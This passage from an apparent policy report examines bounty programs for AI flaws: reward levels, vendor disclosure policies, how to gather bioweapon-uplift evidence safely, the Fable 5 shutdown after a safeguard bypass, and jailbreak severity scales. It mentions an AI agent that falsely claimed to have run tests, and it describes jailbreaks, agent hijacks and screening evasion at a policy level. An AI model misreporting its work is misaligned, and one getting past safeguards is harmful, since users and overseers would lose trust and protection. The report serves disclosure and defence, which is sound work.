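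OpenAI pays most for ordinary security flaws. It had rewarded 409 by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities* reported that the maximum reward rose from $20,000 to $100,000 in 2025. In November 2026 OpenAI kept that maximum for exceptional findings and raised its ordinary rates. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn its finder $30,000. Bonuses for good reports and for loyal finders can raise an exceptional payment to $172,000.

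The company applied the new rates to reports still awaiting a decision and topped up rewards from the previous 30 days. This is a cheap way to discourage people from holding back a discovery until rewards go up.

### What do the price gaps reward?

A finder who could work on any of these problems would probably not choose agent hijacks. The top reward is $7,500 for a hijack and $50,000 for a universal biology jailbreak, so the expected payouts are equal if the finder is 15% as likely to succeed at the jailbreak as at the hijack. For an exceptional security flaw, the break-even likelihood is 7.5%, before bonuses.

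These gaps could exist even if OpenAI considers hijacked agents a serious danger. Universal jailbreaks are scarce and take a lot of work, so a lower price might attract nobody. Security flaws have other buyers, and they can expose every customer's data at once. But people will respond to the prices whatever the reasons, and $7,500 looks low for a reliable way to take over agents that can read email and spend money, which seem likely to become a more attractive target each year.

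The division between the programs also affects how finders write their reports. OpenAI's staff can move a report from one program to the other, and a report of an agent leaking a user's files could plausibly belong in either. The finder has good reason to describe the leak as unauthorized access, which is a security flaw, and to play down the role of the model's behavior. Paying the same amount for the same harm under both programs would remove that incentive.

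Outside contests may pull finders further toward jailbreaks. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports a total of $300,000 in prize money, to be shared among winners, for methods of jailbreaking leading companies' models. Jailbreakers now have several places to earn money, while someone who notices an agent giving false accounts of its work has hardly any.

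### The rest of the industry

OpenAI and Anthropic are unusually willing to pay for reports of AI flaws of any kind. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* examined 264 AI vendors from product lists by the market analyst Gartner and tracked changes in their policies up to August 2025. Of these vendors, 96 had no channel for reporting flaws, and only 48 mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Tripadvisor was the first to mention them, in 2018, when it announced that its AI product was out of scope.

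The researchers sorted the vendors into three groups. Forty-six explained how to report AI flaws, though some offered no reward. Another 115 accepted reports without mentioning AI, and 103 either had no reporting channel or refused AI reports. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaks, but only three accepted reports of them. Seven mentioned hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and one accepted reports of them.

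Of 33 bounty programs with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same for AI flaws as for traditional ones. Nine paid more than they did for most traditional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. No program paid more for an AI flaw than its top reward for a traditional flaw.

These figures have limits. A vendor may still act on a report that its policy doesn't cover, as the maker of the coding tool Cursor has done. The researchers also had no access to private bounties or companies' own testing, and the study came too early to include OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty. But these limits are unlikely to explain why 96 companies that sell AI products have no published address for reporting a flaw in them.

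The study also collected the large companies' reasons for not paying for reports of jailbreaks and harmful output. Google says in its policy that a jailbreak "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing jailbreaks entirely may be infeasible. Amazon says some of these problems have no clear effect on security, and Meta says some can't be reproduced consistently. Google has a separate reward program for abuse, and Microsoft publishes severity ratings for AI flaws. Both companies therefore pay for some AI flaws but reject most of what an ordinary user would find alarming.

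### How narrow should the rules be?

The companies have a good case for narrow rules. A model can produce harmful text in endless variations, and a company that paid for each one would pay repeatedly for the same problem. Its staff would also have to read every submission, and AI-written reports can quickly overwhelm a small team, as has happened with software bounties. Limiting rewards to universal jailbreaks or reproducible hijacks gives finders a clear target and engineers reports they can act on.

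Google's argument about the user's own session is weaker. It makes sense for data theft, where the victims are other users. But when a user wants help with a weapon, the danger starts in that user's own session and extends to people who don't have accounts.

The vendor study takes statements like Google's as an admission that companies are selling products they can never fully fix. It recommends that vendors at least track harmful outputs through dedicated reporting channels and share the data with outside researchers, though it doesn't demand rewards for every kind of harmful output. According to the study, discrimination, toxic content and misinformation make up 41% of incidents in a public database, but only 5% of vendors accept reports about them. The database relies on news coverage and volunteers, so it probably exaggerates the share of problems that make good stories, but there would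 still be a gap even if the true share were much lower.

The three sample reports show what narrow rules leave out. The biologist in Report A has transcripts of weapon-relevant help, which alone would probably earn nothing from OpenAI. Its biology program promises a reward only for a universal jailbreak that beats its challenge, though an accepted applicant might get a smaller award for a partial win. Its Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks.

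The researcher in Report B might do better if the model was Fable 5. Anthropic wants its classifiers to stop that model from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, so the researcher could submit the result as a cyber jailbreak. With most other models, the researcher could only sell the flaws one by one to the companies that own the software. Those companies would fix the flaws, but nobody would have paid to learn that the model could find them.

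Report C, about the agent that claimed to have run tests, would almost certainly not qualify under OpenAI's rules for potentially harmful actions by agents. Those rules require plausible and material harm, and the user has one partial transcript of a false statement. That justifies not paying $7,500, but OpenAI would still have good reason to accept the report, because fifty similar reports from different users would be strong evidence of a pattern that no single user could demonstrate.

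Companies could keep their narrow rules for large rewards and accept a much wider range of reports through a simple form. They could pay a small fixed fee, perhaps a few hundred dollars, when a report outside those rules leads to a change in the model or its safeguards. The fee would be too small to make faking worthwhile for most people, and finders would not have to turn a modest observation into a universal jailbreak to get paid.

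## How can a program pay for evidence of bioweapon uplift without producing weapon knowledge?

A simple form and a small fee would suit Report C, because nobody can hurt anyone with a transcript about imaginary software tests. Report A needs more care, because the biologist's transcripts may themselves be dangerous.

Nobody can take back a correct method for making a pathogen once it leaks, and few people can tell whether a method is correct. When Anthropic had people test Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, reviewers found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten and doses that were guesses. Users who knew enough to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others included them in their plans. A payer without expert help may therefore reward a report of a method that wouldn't work, or leave a report of a real danger in an ordinary support queue. But using experts is also risky, because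 a list of their corrections could turn a plan that would fail into one that might work.

The program should start with the kind of evidence that creates the least new weapon knowledge, and ask for more only if it is still unclear whether the AI provides uplift.

### Questions with known answers

The safest evidence is a model's score on a fixed set of questions whose answers the payer already has. The payer can run the test itself and record only the score. One widely used set, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers problems that arise in lab work. Experts average 22% on it, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 58%.

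METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI models, explains that companies could once use scores like these to help rule out danger by showing that a model did worse than experts. Models now beat experts on most such tests, so a high score is no longer much evidence of how dangerous a model is. Hong and colleagues also point out that experts write the questions in technical language. A novice, by contrast, may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer.

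Any fixed set of tasks has gaps. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, calls itself "far from comprehensive", and an agent can do most of its tasks by writing code. Automatic grading can also be wrong. Anthropic plans to drop one test of DNA design because the scoring may reject approaches that would work and pass some that wouldn't.

A question set creates little new knowledge because somebody has already written the answers. The questions still need protection because they show which steps experts consider important. A leak would also spoil the test. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, a few participants found questions from two public sets online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one set early.

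### Harmless stand-ins

A stand-in task requires skills similar to those for the dangerous one but yields a harmless product. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices tried to produce a virus that is commonly used in gene therapy and doesn't cause disease. It carried a gene that makes cells glow green, which let the researchers check whether an intermediate step had worked.

Harmless stand-in tasks also work on a computer. Anthropic and the company Dyno Therapeutics gave models 1,000 unpublished variants of one virus's outer shell and asked which would assemble correctly. They also asked models to design RNA sequences that scored well on an unnamed measurement. Dyno had already given this design task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology, and Mythos 5.1 matched the best of them. These results are good evidence of general skill in biological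 design, and the models didn't have to design anything harmful to produce them.

The weakness of a stand-in task is how much it differs from the real one. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory, simplified some steps and tested the steps separately, so participants never had to obtain materials or carry out a project from beginning to end. Success at the stand-in would not prove that someone could make a weapon. A closer stand-in would be more informative but would also teach participants more of the dangerous skill, so payers should prefer tasks that ordinary laboratory courses already teach.

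Harmless tasks that stand in for weapons work probably provide the best kind of evidence to buy from outsiders. A program could openly offer money to anyone who shows that a new model lets beginners do such a task when beginners with last year's models couldn't. A leaked report would then do little damage.

### Experts in a closed room

Neither method shows whether a whole plan makes sense. For that, the payer needs experts to read one.

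For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had the same graders rate five teams, two with specialists in plant disease and three with general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which teams had them, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but a comparison group without the model would have been better evidence than their opinion.

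In a separate exercise, scientists on an Anthropic fellowship tried to design a new or enhanced agent with the model's help. Graders rated the plans marginally feasible because they had significant gaps. Anthropic concluded that the model may be able to help people make known weapons, but not replace the rare expertise needed for new ones. In an outside review, MCNAIR notes that this conclusion rests mostly on weaknesses people saw in the model during this kind of testing. Different testers might have gotten better work from the model.

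Expert grading is the most hazardous of these methods because someone has to produce the plan being graded. The work should happen on computers the payer controls, and graders should record scores but not corrections. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a rubric with 14 elements that a workable protocol should contain. With a rubric like this, a payer could keep the total score and destroy the plan.

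Graders should also tell the finder only whether they will be paid, and only after a delay, unlike in Anthropic's public jailbreak challenge, which graded answers immediately. A chatbot's advice is less useful to a novice who can't tell which parts are wrong, and a grader who replies "this would work except for the third step" supplies the missing expertise.

### Trials with and without the model

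A controlled trial is the only one of these methods that measures uplift directly.

Such trials were rare until recently. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven leading AI companies and found that only Anthropic had reported one. Anthropic ran another with biologists in 2026 for its model Claude Mythos Preview, and *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's report, gives some of the figures. The table shows them alongside the trials by Hong, Zhang and the makers of Beam.

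| Trial | Participants | Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 (Future of Life Institute) | Groups of 8 to 10 contractors | Up to two days planning how to acquire a bioweapon | Internet, with or without Claude | Notable uplift |
| Hong and colleagues, 2025 | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work on a harmless virus | Internet, with or without models | 5.2% finished the core tasks with models, 6.6% without |
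| Zhang and colleagues, published 2026 | 57 novices | Biology problems on a computer, up to 13 hours each | Internet, with or without models | 4.16 times as accurate with models |
| Anthropic, 2026 (*RSP Evaluations*) | Trained biologists | Written virology protocol | Mythos Preview or the older Opus 4.6 | 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026 | A few novices | Written plan for reconstructing a virus | Beam or Kimi K3, under false names | No statistically significant result |

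The first result in the table comes from Zhang and colleagues, who report that Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 partly because of the company's early trials.

Models clearly help people more with work on a computer than with work at a laboratory bench, as the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also notes. Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of their eight question sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the best out of the models. In the laboratory, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learning to handle cells need to watch someone do it.

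The laboratory result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. People with models got further than the others at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Across all the tasks combined, models made success an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The researchers had planned for far higher completion rates, about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If a payer rewarded only findings that a trial like this confirmed, nearly two thirds of finders who correctly reported a doubling would get nothing.

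No finder could afford such a trial. METR puts the cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and the trial took four people more than a year. Companies released four new leading models while it ran. METR suggests running large trials about every six months and using quicker tests in between, which seems sensible for models that a company can still restrict after release. A bounty program can help choose what the next trial should examine.

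Even an inconclusive trial can be worth paying for. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the laboratory results and one another's forecasts.

The laboratory trial probably created less dangerous knowledge than planning trials, which take place entirely on paper. Its participants made a harmless virus, and a board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security reviewed the results before allowing publication. In a planning trial, every participant writes a weapon plan, including those without the model, so a trial with 40 people leaves 40 plans to guard or destroy.

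### What a preset challenge leaves out

OpenAI's biology bounties limit what finders create by paying for a jailbreak that gets answers to a fixed set of questions. Once finders have those answers, they gain nothing by asking about anything else, and they don't need to prove that the answers work. The questions are the same for everyone, so a hundred entrants will mostly produce versions of the same few answers.

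Those answers may still be dangerous, and the entrants see them. A program could avoid this by rewarding jailbreaks of a test copy of the model that has been trained to refuse questions about a harmless subject.

A preset challenge finds only what its designers thought of. Suppose a virologist notices that a chatbot is unusually helpful with a step that none of the questions covers. The virologist has no jailbreak and no answers to the official questions, so they can't claim a reward, even though the payer needed outsiders for this kind of discovery.

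A payer can keep the safety of preset questions and still reward this virologist by buying new questions. The virologist would name a broad area from a published list, without describing the step or the model's output. This first message should stay vague because even a topic can be hazardous if few people have thought of it. An expert working for the payer would then call the virologist, write a suitable question and test the model against the baseline. If the model did much better, the virologist would earn the same reward as for an official question.

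### Redesigned toxins

Biologists have already had to report dangerous findings without publishing instructions. The best example began in October 2023, when Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft used freely available AI tools to redesign ricin, a well-known poison, on a computer for a workshop case study. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for dangerous requests. Two of them agreed to test their software on the redesigned versions, and thousands got through.

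Microsoft then worked confidentially for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organizations and officials. The team extended the test to 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses. It generated more than 75,000 variants in total, according to Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025). The variants existed only as computer files, and the team used software to predict which ones were likely to work.

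By about July 2024 the makers of the screening software had improved it, and the team told DNA companies worldwide about the flaw and the fix. The full paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in October 2025. GlobalSpec reported that the updated software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences.

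The team still had to decide what to publish. Some advisers wanted to publish everything and others as little as possible, and the journal's reviewers asked for details the team had withheld. According to Microsoft Research, the team settled this by asking whether each piece of data would make an attack easier than it already was with public tools, which is the same comparison that defines uplift. The team sorted the sensitive material into three tiers: the redesigned sequences, the sequences with a record of which ones the software caught, and the code.

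Researchers can apply for this material to IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit. They give their identity, affiliation and purpose, and a committee of experts decides. Rejected applicants learn why and can respond. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* adds that approved users sign agreements, that IBBIS can release material once the risk has passed, and that Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the system running.

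The fix has held up fairly well. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) gave the software a harder version of the test in a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. Two of the four updated tools did well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. The researchers also cite laboratory work with harmless proteins suggesting that current AI tools may struggle to make variants that both function and escape the updated software. They expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve.

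A bounty program could copy the tiers. The public would see the name of the model and the kind of problem, vetted reviewers would see test scores, and only a few people would see transcripts. The program would find it harder to copy the practice of waiting for a fix before going public, because Microsoft's partners had software they could update. If a developer can't remove a capability from a model, waiting for a fix may keep the report secret forever, so somebody should review each sealed report on a fixed date.

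### The influenza orders

The second precedent tested the DNA companies. In *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) describe ordering from 38 suppliers disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people. The FBI had approved the test, as Esvelt told the US Senate in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* (2024). The orders were placed under a pseudonym from a nonprofit that had an office but no laboratory.

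Thirty-six suppliers shipped fragments, and only one asked for proof that a third party had authorized the work. That supplier was asking about ricin, which the team had also ordered, and it sent the influenza fragments without comment. Several weeks after law enforcement was supposed to have spoken to the suppliers, the team ordered undisguised fragments from eight American companies, and all eight shipped them.

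To show that the fragments could be put together, the researchers ordered and assembled harmless sequences that behave the same way in the laboratory but can't produce viral proteins. They never put the real fragments together. They also told the suppliers privately and waited more than 90 days before going public.

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, called the study misleading. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, the group said that the companies knew the orders were connected with well-known laboratories at MIT, and that its members had screened them correctly. Edison and colleagues agree that several members recognized the sequences, and report that those companies shipped them because each fragment was legal and harmless by itself. The test therefore can't show how many companies failed to recognize the sequences,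 but it is much better evidence for the researchers' main point, that the rules allowed the sales.

For a bounty, the most useful part is the harmless copy, which the team used to prove the one doubtful step, leaving others to infer the rest. The advance approval is also worth adopting, but someone who stumbles on a problem in a public chatbot can't have arranged it.

### Vetted access or open entry?

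Opening a program to everyone brings in more people and ideas, including experts the payer has never heard of, but vetting keeps hazardous material among fewer people, which makes a leak less likely. Suppose each person who holds a dangerous transcript has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in any year. With 5 holders, the chance of at least one leak within ten years is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%. With 200 holders, it is 86%.

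Vetting can control who gets three things a malicious entrant couldn't get elsewhere: the payer's questions, a model without safeguards, and a grader's judgment of whether an answer was right. It can't stop people from questioning a public chatbot. Nearly 90% of participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from models despite the safeguards.

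The payer should therefore accept a short, harmless notice from anyone and vet people only before giving them sensitive material. It should check identity, purpose and relevant skill, without requiring a famous university or a narrow specialty. The general microbiologists in Anthropic's test did almost as well as the specialists. Explaining rejections, as IBBIS does, would also help, because an honest expert without a university post could then supply whatever was missing.

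### What should happen to Report A?

The biologist should first send a notice without the transcripts. It should give the model's name and version, the dates, and the account or conversation number, so the developer can find the exchange in its logs. It should also name the general kind of help the model gave, chosen from the payer's list, and say whether the biologist used a jailbreak, how many attempts it took, and who else has seen the result. If the biologist tried the same questions with a search engine or an older model, the notice should say only whether that worked.

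The biologist should never write down corrections to the model's advice, steps it left out, or which parts would work. The biologist also shouldn't combine several conversations into one clear summary, ask the model for a more complete answer to strengthen the case, or try anything in a laboratory. Any of these would create something more dangerous than what the chatbot produced. The existing transcripts should stay offline until the payer arranges to collect or destroy them. If the payer is a government or charity without access to the developer's logs, one or two experts could read the transcripts in a closed room.

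The payer should then take over and have a nonspecialist ask the new model for the same kind of help with a harmless stand-in. It should repeat this with an older model and a search engine, and have experts grade the results without knowing which tool produced them. If the new model does much better, the subject is a good candidate for the next large trial.

The payer should split the reward for Report A into two payments. The biologist has probably found a safeguard failure, and should receive a fixed sum, perhaps $3,000, once the logs confirm that the model gave help it should have refused. The biologist should receive a further sum, perhaps $12,000, if the payer's tests show uplift over a baseline. Only the first payment is due for now, because the report includes no baseline. Longer or more detailed transcripts should not increase either payment, and a finder who keeps extracting dangerous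 text after the payer has said to stop should lose the second. This biologist shouldn't lose money for enclosing the transcripts, because no one had explained the rules yet.

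## How should reports of cyber capability be scored and paid?

Report B, the list of software flaws a model found, is easier to check than the biologist's transcripts, because an expert can confirm a flaw on an isolated computer without endangering anyone. It is harder to tell how much the model adds to what attackers can already do. Claude Fable 5 went off the market in June 2026 for almost three weeks because of a disagreement over that question.

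### The Fable 5 shutdown

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive security work.

On the night of Thursday, June 11, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its own researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called senior officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An official said the administration then spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. But a source at Anthropic described less warning, telling Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without explaining it, and gave the company 90 minutes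 to take both models down.

At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter imposing export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 came back on July 1 with a new classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often.

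Both sides accepted that the researchers had got past a safeguard, but they disagreed about how much it mattered. The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner", according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would not have acted if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in calls with officials that the bypass was narrow. After the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, but he gave no verdict on the original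 report.

Amazon has said very little. Its spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and now runs Luta Security, gave the closest thing to an independent reading of the report, though Anthropic had chosen to show it to her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report", and that defenders need AI models to do what the report described.

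Anthropic's best evidence is its test of other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 were among those that found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the report's one demonstration of an attack. But Anthropic gave no success rates or costs, so readers can't tell how easily the models did it. Suppose Fable 5 finds a flaw in one run out of two, at $10 a run, and an older model finds it in one run out of 500, at $2 a run. Finding the flaw would cost $20 on average with Fable 5 and $1,000 with the older model.

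Even so, Anthropic seems to have been right that this finding gave attackers little they didn't already have. Others had access to the models it used for comparison and could repeat the test, and the government has published no evidence against Anthropic's claim.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking, which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. A grader scores each jailbreak on four axes.

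| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak considerably speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or easy enough to find that it might as well be |

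Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, and ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. If the model produces many wrong answers and only an expert can pick out the right ones, the capability gain is lower because the attacker still needs that expertise.

The grader adds the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. In the company's examples, a public prompt that turns off a model's safety behavior across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, and help with a textbook database attack is rated CJS-0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

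If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however public or easy it is. Otherwise the sum sets a minimum rating, which graders may raise but not lower. They might raise it because the model has revealed a serious and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, because no fix is likely soon, or because the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another unresolved problem.

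If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the finding that led to Fable 5's shutdown would be rated CJS-0. On June 12, the scale would have given both sides a specific question to test, but it wouldn't have ended the argument, because somebody would still have had to measure the capability gain.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the capability gain is zero and scoring stops, because every scanner already detects it.

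A moving baseline gives finders a reason to report early. Suppose a capability finding would earn $20,000 now, but there is a 60% chance that a free model will match the result within six months and make the finding worthless. If the reward stays the same, waiting six months is worth $8,000 on average. Waiting would make sense only if the payer raised the reward above $50,000.

The payer could abuse the same rule by leaving a report unopened until a free model matched the reported capability. The payer should therefore measure the capability gain against whatever was available on the day the report arrived.

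Famous flaws also make poor test material. Today's models were trained on text about Log4Shell, so a model that spots it may only be repeating that text. A fair comparison needs unpublished flaws or flaws that the payer has planted in private code.

Capability gain, which measures every jailbreak against other models, is a bad measure of how dangerous AI models have become overall. The nonprofit FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood them. If an attacker can cheaply get similar help from one of the weaker products, a new jailbreak of Fable 5 adds little and scores low, even though the public is no safer than if it had scored high. Capability gain is still the right measure for deciding what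 to do about one product, but a payer should keep the raw results as well.

### Critics and rival scales

Anthropic modeled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* calls the four axes a solid foundation but warns against repeating the mistakes people made with CVSS. For years US agencies set patching deadlines mainly by CVSS scores, which ignore whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and whether attackers can reach the affected machine. The federal cybersecurity agency has since replaced that approach. The newsletter argues that context matters for jailbreaks too, since a jailbreak is far more serious in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot.

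That objection is strong when an attacker hijacks somebody else's agent, but weaker when the attacker uses their own account to ask for help, because they can then choose the most useful product.

Resilient Cyber also proposes that a neutral organization own the scale, and suggests the security nonprofit OWASP, which is working on a scoring system for AI flaws in general. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, but neutral ownership is still a good idea.

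CNAS proposes four axes of its own for governments to use: how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, how dangerous the resulting help is, how many people can obtain the method, and depth. Depth means whether the jailbreak keeps working through a long conversation or a long agent task, or only for a single exchange. Depth would be a useful addition because a serious intrusion takes many steps, and a jailbreak that fails after the first answer may be of little help to an attacker.

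In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. The companies are therefore still writing the scale that would be used to grade their own models.

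### What if the scale set the prices?

Anthropic designed its scale to decide how quickly to respond to a jailbreak and doesn't use it to set rewards. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) points out that Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing. But another payer might well base its rewards on a published severity score.

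Suppose it offered $2,000 a point, with each axis running from 0 to 4. The scores below are invented.

| What the finder does | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a crude jailbreak in confidence | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | $12,000 |
| Posts it anonymously before reporting it | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | $20,000 |
| Posts it, then spends a week making it reliable | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | $26,000 |

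The finder more than doubles the reward by leaking the jailbreak and improving it, but the payer learns nothing more about the model. A price list based on the five levels could be worse, because each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it, and prices would probably rise to match.

Discoverability should have no effect on the reward. It belongs in a severity scale because a public technique needs a faster fix. But if rewards rose with discoverability, they would be highest for a technique that anyone could find in an afternoon and lowest for one that took a specialist months, even though the specialist is the one who needs the money to make the search worthwhile.

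Paying more for jailbreaks that are easier to weaponize creates the problem that German police ran into with plutonium, because a buyer's interest in a better product gives the seller a reason to make one. The payer's own staff can estimate how much work it would take to weaponize a crude jailbreak, and use that estimate to decide how urgently to fix it.

It is less clear whether the reward should increase with breadth, the range of tasks a jailbreak works on. The payer can test the submitted jailbreak on a private set of tasks, so the finder needn't collect examples. But a finder who knows that breadth raises the reward will still try to generalize the method before submitting it. A small, capped bonus seems the most a payer could safely offer.

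Capability gain over older models is the best basis for a reward, because a finder can't change what those models can do. Finders can still inflate the gain with their own tools and expertise, so the payer can have its own engineer repeat the work. Finders can also inflate it by pushing the model toward more dangerous output, so the payer can measure the gain on its own test programs and ignore how alarming the finder's examples are.

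Mozilla's bounty program scores jailbreaks differently. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives 25% of the weight to the share of AI companies affected, 15% to the share of models affected, 30% to how many subjects the method transfers to, and 30% to the quality of the output. In its worked example, a jailbreak that affects 3 of 5 companies, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with 80% quality, scores 6.95 out of 10. Leaking a method doesn't raise this score, which is an improvement for a payer. But adapting the same jailbreak to the other two companies would add one point, and the formula doesn't account for whether the output was available elsewhere.

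If payers rewarded only capability gain, reports like Amazon's would earn nothing. Anthropic said that report revealed no special capability, but the company trained a new classifier because of it. Payers should therefore add a flat fee, perhaps $2,000, for any report that leads them to change a safeguard.

The program should also be careful about what raises a report's level. If a serious flaw in widely used software raised the reward, finders would look for such flaws in other people's products. The lack of a quick fix is a safer reason to pay more, because the finder can't cause it.

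### When one report can halt a product

After June 2026, a report about a leading model could be worth far more to some people than any bounty. Suppose a product earns $20 million a day and a rival picks up a tenth of the sales lost during a 19-day shutdown. The rival would gain $38 million, so it would gladly submit the report without a bounty.

Amazon had conflicting interests. It is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud service, so the shutdown hurt it financially, but it also develops its own models. No public evidence suggests that it acted in bad faith. Axios didn't name the other companies that called.

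A competitor's report may still be true, so the payer should read it. The payer should also ask every finder to declare any commercial interest, pay nothing to competitors, and have someone neutral repeat the result before anyone acts on it.

Customers have the opposite motive. A company that has built its business on a model may prefer to say nothing about a problem, because reporting it could mean losing access to the model for weeks. A dishonest finder could also demand money from the developer in return for not calling the White House. Published prices make such demands harder, provided the developer never pays more for silence.

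The developer's incentives may be the worst affected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers already gain by understating severity, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing. A high score might now also lose them weeks of sales. The rule against lowering a level offers little protection, since a developer that wants a low level can award fewer points from the start.

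Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading rules and let finders appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with senior managers' approval, and it would publish how often it did so. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which does this kind of testing and might be paid to do more of it, but the proposal is sensible. For a finding serious enough to halt a product, though, an appeal would come too late, so an outside examiner should measure the capability gain from the start.

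The government could also respond less drastically. CNAS lists several steps short of cutting off the public, including fixing the particular jailbreak, changing the safeguards more broadly, and checking users' identities. Fable 5 already passes blocked requests to an older model. Anthropic could have passed every request about hacking to that model for the few days an examiner might need, and left everything else running. An attacker would have lost access just as quickly, a rival would have gained much less, and customers would have had less reason to keep quiet about the next problem.

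### What may finders attack?

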